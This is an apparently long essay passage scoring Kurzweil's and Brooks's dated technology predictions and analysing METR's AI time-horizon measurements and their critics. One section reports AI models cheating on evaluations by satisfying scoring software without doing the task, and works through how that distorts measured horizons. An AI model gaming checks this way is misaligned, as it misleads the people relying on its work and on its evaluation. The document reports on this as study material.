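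The argument grew out of a complaint Dennett had made earlier in Brooklyn, where he said that Alan Turing's test, which he otherwise admired, had encouraged deception ever since. He called the friendly human manner of products like Siri "false advertising" and expected companies to sell artificial companions to lonely old people. Kurzweil chose the Turing test as his mark of success for 2029, so he was looking forward to an ability that Dennett wanted to outlaw.

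Dennett's warning applies to any chatbot that talks well enough for people to treat it as a person, whether or not it is superintelligent or can think. He believed even experts could hardly help treating such a chatbot this way. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a mild version of his proposal. It requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious.

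Enforcement is harder than with money. Dennett suggested a hidden mark like the pattern on banknotes that stops many photocopiers from copying them. Companies can put a statistical mark in a model's text by slightly favouring certain words, but a second program can usually remove the mark by rephrasing the text. Anyone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can also leave the mark out.

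## The dated predictions of Kurzweil and Brooks, scored

Dennett attached few dates to his warnings, and most of Kurzweil's other critics attached none, so nobody can score their warnings as they can Kurzweil's predictions. Rodney Brooks is an exception. On January 1, 2018, he published tables of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every January since. Kurzweil's largest set of dated predictions is in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Both men have scored their own predictions and were fairly pleased with the results.

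### Kurzweil's own marks

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure that others often repeat, as the programmer Dan Luu notes in a review of several futurists' records. "Essentially correct" means that Kurzweil expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He defends the category by pointing out that his book gave its predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

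In January 2010 Kurzweil had given a different tally, rating 102 of 108 predictions (94%) correct or essentially correct. By the autumn he had divided the same book into 147 predictions and rated 17 of them partially correct, up from three. The percentage evidently depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. His grading scale is also favorable to him, because three of its four grades contain the word "correct".

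Some of the predictions were right. In the late 1990s, when a typical laptop weighed about three kilograms, Kurzweil wrote that people in 2009 would mainly use portable computers. In the third quarter of 2008, manufacturers shipped 38.6 million laptops and 38.5 million desktops, the first time laptops had led worldwide. People keep old desktops for years, so laptop use lagged behind shipments, but if smartphones count as computers, he was right by a wide margin.

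Kurzweil's prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies is disputed. He rated it "essentially correct", counting a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, and the computer and printer on a nearby desk. He added that processors with several cores would soon take the total past a dozen, but most people would call a processor with four cores one computer. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, asked how many of these devices were networked at all, apart from a phone and its wireless earpiece. A lenient marker could credit the prediction with getting the direction right, but a strict one would fail it.

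Rennie's general complaint was that the predictions have too many loopholes. In 2005 Kurzweil told the TED conference that computers would disappear by 2010, into clothing and the surroundings. Taken literally, the prediction failed. Rennie replied that if it only meant that phones and tablets would do a computer's work, it had already come true when Kurzweil made it, since the BlackBerry smartphone came out in 2002. Kurzweil's 2010 essay is open to the same complaint, because it cites a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets as evidence that computers were now commonly embedded in clothing.

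Rennie was less convincing about Kurzweil's best-known success, the forecast in his first book that ordinary people would use portable computers to reach worldwide information networks. Rennie pointed out that in 1987 the French were already buying train tickets and sending messages on nearly three million Minitel terminals. But he also quoted a newspaper article from that year that called an online society in the United States "illusory." If informed people doubted that Americans would ever want one, Kurzweil deserves credit for saying they would, even though the idea wasn't his.

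Lateness is a separate problem. Kurzweil predicted that the fastest supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. The actual machine reached about a tenth of that, and one critic called the prediction "laughably wrong". Kurzweil answered that IBM was already building a 20-quadrillion machine, which arrived in 2012. Both descriptions are accurate, because when a quantity grows this fast, a tenfold error in its level is an error of only three years in its date. Forecasters therefore prefer to measure the error in years, which is reasonable if what matters is roughly when a technology arrives. But Kurzweil originally intended his method for inventors, and an inventor who needed that computing power in 2009 would have had only about a tenth of it.

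### Marks from volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an outside assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate as many as they liked from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". A second group rated the same predictions through Youtopia, a website for volunteers. Armstrong had earlier rated ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five at least partly true, which made him the most generous marker apart from Kurzweil.

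He repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019. According to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, each volunteer received 105 statements in random order. Of the 46 who signed up, 34 returned ratings and 24 rated every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the percentages.

| Markers | Predictions | True or mostly true | In between | False or mostly false |
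|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil scored his predictions for 2009 at least twice as high as either group did. The volunteers may have been too harsh, since some probably didn't know about products that already existed, and "commonly used" can mean anything from "on sale" to "in most homes". But those explanations would have to account for a difference of more than 40 percentage points. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

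It is hard to say how good 42% is. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were specific rather than a series of yes-or-no guesses. But nobody has a chance rate to compare the score with, and the predictions vary greatly in difficulty. For example, one passage of the book says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, though local roads are still mostly conventional. The assessment treated this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks even though the only interesting claim was wrong.

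The predictions also depend on one another. As a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out, someone could make a thousand predictions about computer speeds at successive minutes, and they would nearly all succeed or fail together. If n predictions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 147 predictions and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about nine. The correlation here is a guess, but Kurzweil derived most of his predictions from a single theory about computing, so his long list is a much smaller test of his method than it looks.

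The predictions for 2019 scored worse, which fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that forecasting errors grow with the length of the forecast. Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, realistic enough that a person might not know whether someone else was physically in the room. Every volunteer who rated this prediction called it false, as did every volunteer who rated his prediction of a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. He did better on social questions. He predicted that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did, and the volunteers rated this mostly true.

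Kurzweil's hardware predictions generally did badly. He expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a prevalent form of computer circuit by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. He also expected most of the world's computation to go to massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection. Genetic algorithms never became that important, but his emphasis on neural networks looks much better now than it did in 1999. Another commenter on Armstrong's post thought Kurzweil's software forecasts had been better than those about hardware and biology. This is almost the opposite of what Lanier and Allen would have expected, since they had centred their case against him on software.

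Some people think Kurzweil predicts the right events but gets the dates wrong. They suggest that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, he might be ten years early on everything, or he might expect change to happen twice as fast as it does. The two errors look the same for a ten-year forecast but not for a longer one. Counting from 1999, his forecast for 2029 would come true in 2039 if he is always ten years early, and in 2059 if he doubles the speed. Neither rule seems to hold for all his predictions. Two that had failed, that most meetings and most teaching would be remote, came true in many countries because of a pandemic, within months after the period the volunteers were marking. Machine conversation, the subject of his most famous date, has also progressed much faster than the rest.

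### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 has stricter terms than any of his predictions for 2009. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, made it the first wager on the website Long Bets, with $20,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor bet that no machine would pass by then, arguing that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, much of which people never put into words.

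Their rules call for three judges. Each judge interviews three people and one machine by typed messages, spending two hours with each, and ranks the four by how human they seemed. The machine passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much shorter test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant held two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a young, introverted character who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They chose Eliza, the 1966 program that Dennett used as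 a warning, 23% of the time.

Alan Turing himself wrote in 1950 of five minutes of questioning and an "average interrogator", so the study is close to the test he described. (He expected machines to do well at it by about 2000.) It is a long way from the terms of the bet. The participants were students and paid volunteers, while Kapor and Kurzweil's judges will presumably know what to look for, and two hours contain 24 conversations of five minutes. If a machine survives each stretch of five minutes with probability s, its chance of surviving the whole interview is

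s²⁴

If GPT-4.5 had an independent 73% chance of passing each five-minute stretch, its chance of passing all 24 in a two-hour interview would be about one in 1,900. To have an even chance, it would need to pass each stretch 97% of the time. This calculation underestimates GPT-4.5's chances, since some of the participants who picked correctly were only guessing, and a machine that has fooled someone for an hour may be more likely to fool them for the next five minutes. Still, Kurzweil and Kapor had good reason to want a long test, because two hours also gives the judge time to return to an earlier remark and check it, which a five-minute test leaves little time for.

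Kurzweil also considered narrowly losing the bet. In a film he made around the time of his 2010 essay, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029, so Kapor wins the money, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil says his vision would still have been "essentially correct". That's fair when he is compared with people who said "never" or "in centuries". But he didn't include the extra four years in his forecast, and a forecaster who can add a few years afterwards has not really given a date.

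Interest in the Turing test has faded as machines have improved at it. In 2018, Brooks predicted that the press and researchers would generally stop treating it as a valid measure of progress, though no earlier than 2022. He notes that the excited coverage of ChatGPT in late 2022 did not mention the test. Even if a machine wins Kurzweil the bet, few people will now accept the result as proof that it matches human intelligence.

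### Other forecasts of general AI

Other forecasters have moved a long way towards Kurzweil's date. In late July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 (about 1,800 contributors) and the first general AI system for October 2032 (about 1,900). To meet the weaker definition, a single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. To meet the stronger one, it has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose the machine, much as in the Kapor bet, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

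The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from a panel it surveyed in April and May 2026, but it asked about a higher standard, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median date among "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

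Those dates are conditional, so the typical expert would put the probability of AI of this kind by 2050 at about 40% (half of 80%), which is less than even. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from differing definitions. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is close to the one for the weakest definition, which is also the closest to what he bet on. But he also claims that AI will do everything a human can by 2029, far earlier than the experts expect it to meet even a standard that leaves out physical work. He can still point out that the AI specialists he met in the late 1990s expected the Turing test to take hundreds of years, and that few of those who disagreed with him then would give the same answer now. This is the best part of his record, though none of the percentages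 reflect it.

### Brooks's three kinds of date

*My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) uses three labels. "No earlier than" a year means Brooks thinks the event will not happen before then. "By" a year means he thinks it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Some predictions have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" year, which gives a window for the event.

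Brooks wanted to hold himself and other forecasters to account, and he tried to say exactly what would count as a prediction coming true. For driverless cars, he said he was predicting sustainable businesses, not demonstrations. He also predicted that people would claim things on his list had already happened when they had not.

Brooks leaned towards late dates because he believes deployment takes decades, but he had evidence that even his own rules of thumb were too optimistic. Engineers defined IPv6, a new internet addressing system, in 1996, when the old one was clearly going to run out of addresses. By his usual reasoning, Brooks would have expected everyone to use it by about 2010. At the end of 2017, it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the category.

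In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. Some months later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked seven more before their dates had arrived because he considered the outcome already clear, which left 19 open.

### Cars, robots and the next big thing

Brooks predicted that battery-electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027. He was right, and now calls that forecast wildly optimistic, though some readers in 2018 were offended by its pessimism. The battery-electric share rose from about 0.6% in 2017 to 5.9% in 2022, doubling roughly every eighteen months. Extending that trend from the start of 2023 would have given 30% by about 2026, a year before Brooks's earliest date. Instead, the share averaged 7.6% in 2023, 8.2% in 2024 and less than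 8.5% in 2025, even though buyers rushed to use a federal tax credit before it ended that September.

Electric car adoption in the United States is a good example of growth that slowed without any technical obstacle. In Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily, 89% of the new cars sold in 2024 were fully electric, and Americans could buy the same batteries. Brooks says electrification is a choice a country makes, and forecasters could not have predicted from battery prices what Americans would choose.

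Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served five metropolitan areas in 2025 and planned to add five more in 2026. To prove Brooks wrong, it would have to go from ten to 50 in one year. He considers that impossible, particularly since Waymo stopped using motorways in May 2026 after safety incidents. If Waymo kept doubling every year, it would reach 40 cities in 2028 and 80 in 2029. The forecast will therefore probably prove correct, but by only a year or two on an optimistic view of Waymo, so it could plausibly have failed.

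Brooks predicted that a robot able to find its way around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold at an affordable price no earlier than 2035. By mid-2026 he had seen no demonstration that met his standard. Amazon's Astro and a vacuum cleaner made by Matic navigate well on one floor but cannot climb a step, and he does not count small four-legged robots because he considers them unsafe around children. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he knows the difficulties better than most people.

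He then says that the dates for the two products are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated the robot yet, although by his own rules the delay makes those dates safer. He seems to treat 2030 and 2035 as the years when he actually expected the products, and to feel that he has done badly if they come much later. This standard is stricter and better than the one in his tables.

Brooks's vaguest prediction was that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He now counts language models as that thing. They became widely famous in 2023, and Google published its paper on the transformer in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the thing would be. A year before he settled on language models, he thought it might be a combination of neural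 networks and symbolic reasoning.

Language models are a form of deep learning, however, so they can't literally be what comes after it. Brooks gave a partial answer in the comments under the original post. When a reader objected that deep learning would not go away, he replied that he had only meant that the excitement would move to "a new poster child". ChatGPT meets that standard. But the prediction's wording is loose in the way that Rennie complained about in Kurzweil, and a strict grader would not give it a clear pass.

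Brooks may have scored himself too harshly on another prediction. He expected systems that could hold a conversation with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and he says he was too optimistic because language models retain only the current exchange. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that lasts between conversations, and it extended that memory the next year. This memory is patchy, but many people would give him at least half a mark.

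### Whether Waymo's taxis are driverless

The most important dispute in Brooks's record is over driverless taxis. He predicted that no major American city would have a service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even within only part of the city, before 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this", eight years early. Brooks does not accept that it proves him wrong, and he no longer lists the prediction as open.

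Brooks's main reason is that people help the cars. Passengers can call customer agents. Other staff watch a car's camera feeds and tell it what to do, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Waymo also pays casual workers around $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open. The companies do not publish how often their staff step in, but he reports a common belief that it happens every few miles.

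The importance of these helpers became obvious on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked busy streets, whereas a city full of human drivers would have coped.

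Brooks now says that he meant "really driverless", but he didn't mention remote staff in his 2018 tables. In the same 2018 post, he wrote that actual unoccupied cars, Waymo's, had just appeared on public roads. An ordinary reader would have taken "driverless" to mean that nobody was in the driver's seat. Remote staff also do not steer, and if one of them can look after 40 cars, each car needs only a fortieth of a driver.

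Brooks has a better argument in the wording of his prediction, which specifies arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. After two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, he says the service decides where to collect him and rarely stops right at his house, so it falls short of a human taxi driver. But a service that takes people between most addresses across a large city meets most of the description, and it arrived much sooner than he expected. The prediction is probably best scored as "mostly wrong".

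Brooks also applies his rules inconsistently. In mid-2026 he relaxed the rules for his 50-city forecast to count services with remote staff, saying the world had "changed out from under me". This doesn't hurt his score, because Waymo will still fall short. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 forecast, he would have to mark it wrong.

### What the marks are worth

A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens before its date. Of the 53 dates in Brooks's original tables, 36 are "no earlier than", six are "not in my lifetime", ten are "by", and one is a bare year. So about four-fifths of them pass if the technology is late, as new technology usually is. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside everything would have an almost perfect record until 2050, but the predictions would be uninformative. Luu gives a similar explanation for the one futurist in his review with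 a score of 100%, who mostly bet against other people's rash forecasts and made very cautious ones of his own.

In Brooks's spaceflight table, none of the "no earlier than" dates has failed, but only two of the four "by" dates were right. Those two were for the next suborbital flight by a private company with people aboard and the next launch of people into orbit on an American rocket. Brooks was wrong that a second company would launch people into orbit by 2022, since Boeing took until 2024. He was also wrong that suborbital tourist flights would happen more than once a week by 2026, because both companies in the business have paused their flights.

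An easy format can still produce valuable forecasts if enough people disagree with them at the time. One way to measure this is to take the probability p that informed people would have given the prediction beforehand, and credit the forecaster with

log₂(1/p)

bits of information if it comes true. A prediction that everyone thinks 95% likely earns 0.07 bits, and one that they think 20% likely earns 2.3. Many of Brooks's forecasts were of the second kind when he made them. He keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars from around 2017, most of them by executives in the industry. Eighteen should have come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none has. Someone who believed the executives in 2018 would have learned a lot from Brooks. His "no earlier than" dates for Mars, by contrast, were later than SpaceX's own but would have surprised few engineers.

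Kurzweil's format has the opposite weakness. He predicts that things will happen, which is riskier, but he often doesn't specify how many people will use them or how well they must work. He can then find a product that fits the prediction, such as the jacket with 18 pockets.

Neither record counts developments that its author made no prediction about. Brooks did not foresee that the cumulative number of Falcon 9 launches would grow by 38% a year, but this did not lower his score because he had made no prediction about that rocket. (The number of launches each year grew by roughly 32% annually, from 18 in 2017 to about 165 in 2025.) About half the launches since 2018 have carried SpaceX's own satellites, so the company did not have to wait for customers, a common cause of delay. In 2018 Brooks also nearly included a prediction of when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out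 because he decided he didn't know enough about the market.

His most serious mistake about AI is also outside the tables, in a remark below them that had no date, so he has never had to score it. He wrote that progress would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", and that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things that people can do. Less than five years later, ChatGPT could write letters, explain tax rules and correct computer programs, which made it much more than a point solution, though not a general intelligence in his sense.

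Brooks and Kurzweil each score their own predictions, which makes both records less reliable because each man, even if he is honest, gains from interpreting his predictions generously. Nobody else can check what Brooks remembers meaning by "driverless" or Kurzweil by "computer". Errors are also more likely to go uncorrected without a second scorer. Brooks says that he has not altered his predictions, but the first restricted taxi service is "no earlier than 2022" in his original post and "no earlier than 2021" in his 2026 tables. In mid-2026 he presented his two latest spaceflight results as proof that he had been correct, then conceded a few paragraphs later that he had been too optimistic about one of them.

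The Kapor bet avoids most of these problems because Kapor and Kurzweil wrote the rules 27 years before the deadline and left the decision to judges. One of Brooks's 2025 ten-year predictions could be scored in a similar way. He expects the success of driverless taxis to depend on how often a person has to intervene, which anyone could check if the companies published the number.

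## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Kurzweil charted the price of computing and had to argue separately that cheap computing would lead to capable machines. Forecasters can now use a chart of AI capabilities from METR, the non-profit that surveyed technical workers about AI. It shows estimates of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. That length has grown exponentially since 2019. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart to Moore's law and reports that investors and researchers search it for signs that the boom is fading. Many of the objections to Kurzweil's curves also apply to this chart, which uses new data.

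### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. A typical one-hour task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, and write a program that does it. The longest take up to 30 hours. Software scores every task.

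The team paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the team described the decline with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. (This logistic curve relates success to task length at one moment. It does not describe growth over the years.)

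OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the curve predicts that o3 has an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and a 36% chance of completing one that takes 3 hours 40 minutes.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so it can be much higher or lower on a particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

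### The trend and what it implies

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240). In January 2026, METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks (METR 2026). The doubling time for the whole period was still about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

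| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

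Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change in METR's task set. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set and 89 on the new one. METR thinks a slight difference in difficulty between the old and new tasks lowered its estimates for the GPT-4 models and raised those for recent ones.

To extrapolate, a forecaster takes Opus 4.5's 320 minutes as the starting point and chooses a doubling time T:

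horizon after d days = 320 minutes × 2^(d/T)

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 18 hours | September 2028 |
| 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 89 days | 92 hours | February 2027 |

The choice of doubling time changes the one-year forecast by a factor of five, but the starting point matters much less. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent horizons by up to a fifth. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was a fifth lower, the forecasts for November 2026 fall to between 14 and 73 hours, but the dates in the last column move by only one to two months. Kurzweil made the same point about his estimates of the brain's computing power.

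Nobody has a rule for deciding which growth rate is right. The 89-day figure describes recent models best but is based on very few of them, while the 207-day figure includes GPT-2, which engineers built using quite different methods. Dror Poleg reports that METR's fitted doubling time, with data to April 2026, was about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. The correction and the new models hardly changed either figure.

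### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. By early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this is why the range for Opus 4.6 was so wide. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical accident. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

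The data on how long people take is also weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extrapolates the trend to tasks that take a working year. Like METR, it leaves out models with measured horizons above 16 hours. This keeps bad measurements out of the fit, but it can also bias the trend downwards, because a model whose true horizon is about 16 hours is included only if it happens to score low.

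METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), based on new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Adding longer tasks postpones the problem, but each extension costs more than the last. To time four people on a task of one working month, METR would have to pay for four months of skilled work.

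Cheating adds another uncertainty. A model sometimes finds a way to satisfy the scoring software without doing the task, so METR's staff check suspicious runs by hand. In June 2026, METR got three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring the cheating in different ways.

In a made-up example, a model honestly completes 40% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, fails 30% and cheats on 30%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With the β of 0.86 from above, the corresponding horizons are 10, 22 and 43 hours. The highest and lowest differ by about two doublings, or six months of progress at the fastest rate. Cheating is plainly failure to someone who wants the work done, but discarding the runs may be a fairer way to measure what the model is capable of, since it might have managed the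 task honestly if it had tried.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks, but in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) he objected to ranking problems by how long they take people. People can solve at a glance some spatial puzzles that defeat an AI, and an AI can do in seconds some jobs that would take a person weeks. The time a task takes people might therefore be a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine.

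For METR's own tasks, the time humans take is a good guide to difficulty for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that it accounted for 83% of the variation in models' average success. But the relationship is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, and compared that with human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

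This weakens the comparison with Moore's law. Transistors can be counted, so doubling them means the same thing on a chip of any size, but doubling a time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day, and a forecaster who extends the line to months or years assumes that it won't.

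METR's estimates also depend on whose time is measured. In Kwa and colleagues' test of real tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems performed as expected from the contractors' times. A horizon of ten hours may therefore correspond to an hour or two for someone who already knows the project.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) checked how much such uncertainties affect the trend. He found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole line without changing its slope. He could not test one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave its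 hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown even faster than the chart shows.

### Succeeding half the time, and at what cost

Marcus also objected to the 50% success threshold. Few employers would keep a programmer who failed at half of the work, so a 50% horizon greatly overstates the length of the jobs a company could hand over to AI. Kwa and colleagues answer that the threshold makes little difference to the trend, since the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. This answers the objection as it applies to growth, but the 50% horizon is still not a good description of reliable work.

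A 50% success rate can still be useful if somebody can easily check the result and let the AI try again. If attempts are independent, at least one of two will succeed 75% of the time. But according to METR's figures, GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more attempts would not have raised its success rate on those tasks as a group much above two-thirds.

Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, then its success rate halves with every additional horizon's worth of work:

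p = 2^(−t/h)

Under this rule, the horizon for 99% success is 1/69 of the horizon for 50%. For Opus 4.5, that is between four and five minutes. METR's logistic curve, with a β of 0.86, gives about a minute and a half. Both formulas fit the middle of the data fairly well, but their estimates differ by a factor of about three at the reliability that a bank or hospital would require. METR has not measured 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

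Ord has also asked about running costs, which METR's chart leaves out. If a model completes longer tasks only by running for longer and using more computing power, part of the trend reflects higher spending. Companies can afford this as long as the cost per hour of human work replaced does not rise. If it rises, a person eventually becomes cheaper, and the longest tasks on the chart have little commercial importance.

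OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, up 62% from September. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that the agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an hour of an agent's time costs about $50, less than an hour of an American software engineer's. So cost does not yet seem to be the main limit at OpenAI, though an hour of an agent's time is worth little when the agent fails.

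### Programming tests and ordinary work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and have answers that software can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that the tasks also involve no other people or agents, few limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

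METR acknowledges these differences. Its researchers scored the original tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. METR later found exponential trends in several fields outside software, though the time horizons differed greatly between fields. Witkin is therefore right that a 12-hour horizon in programming is no evidence of a 12-hour horizon in management or law. But he goes too far in dismissing the trend, because an ability that starts with a shorter horizon and doubles at the same rate will reach 12 hours only some years later.

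Judgement may be harder to improve than performance on messy tasks. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards correct answers, and this works best when the software can check answers quickly. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Linden thought these abilities would grow slowly in neuroscience, which had plenty of data but little insight.

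The best evidence about ordinary work comes from inside AI companies. Ramez Naam, who had earlier argued against a rapid takeoff, uses it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concedes that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, but he argues that the length of real tasks that AI can complete is growing much more slowly than METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

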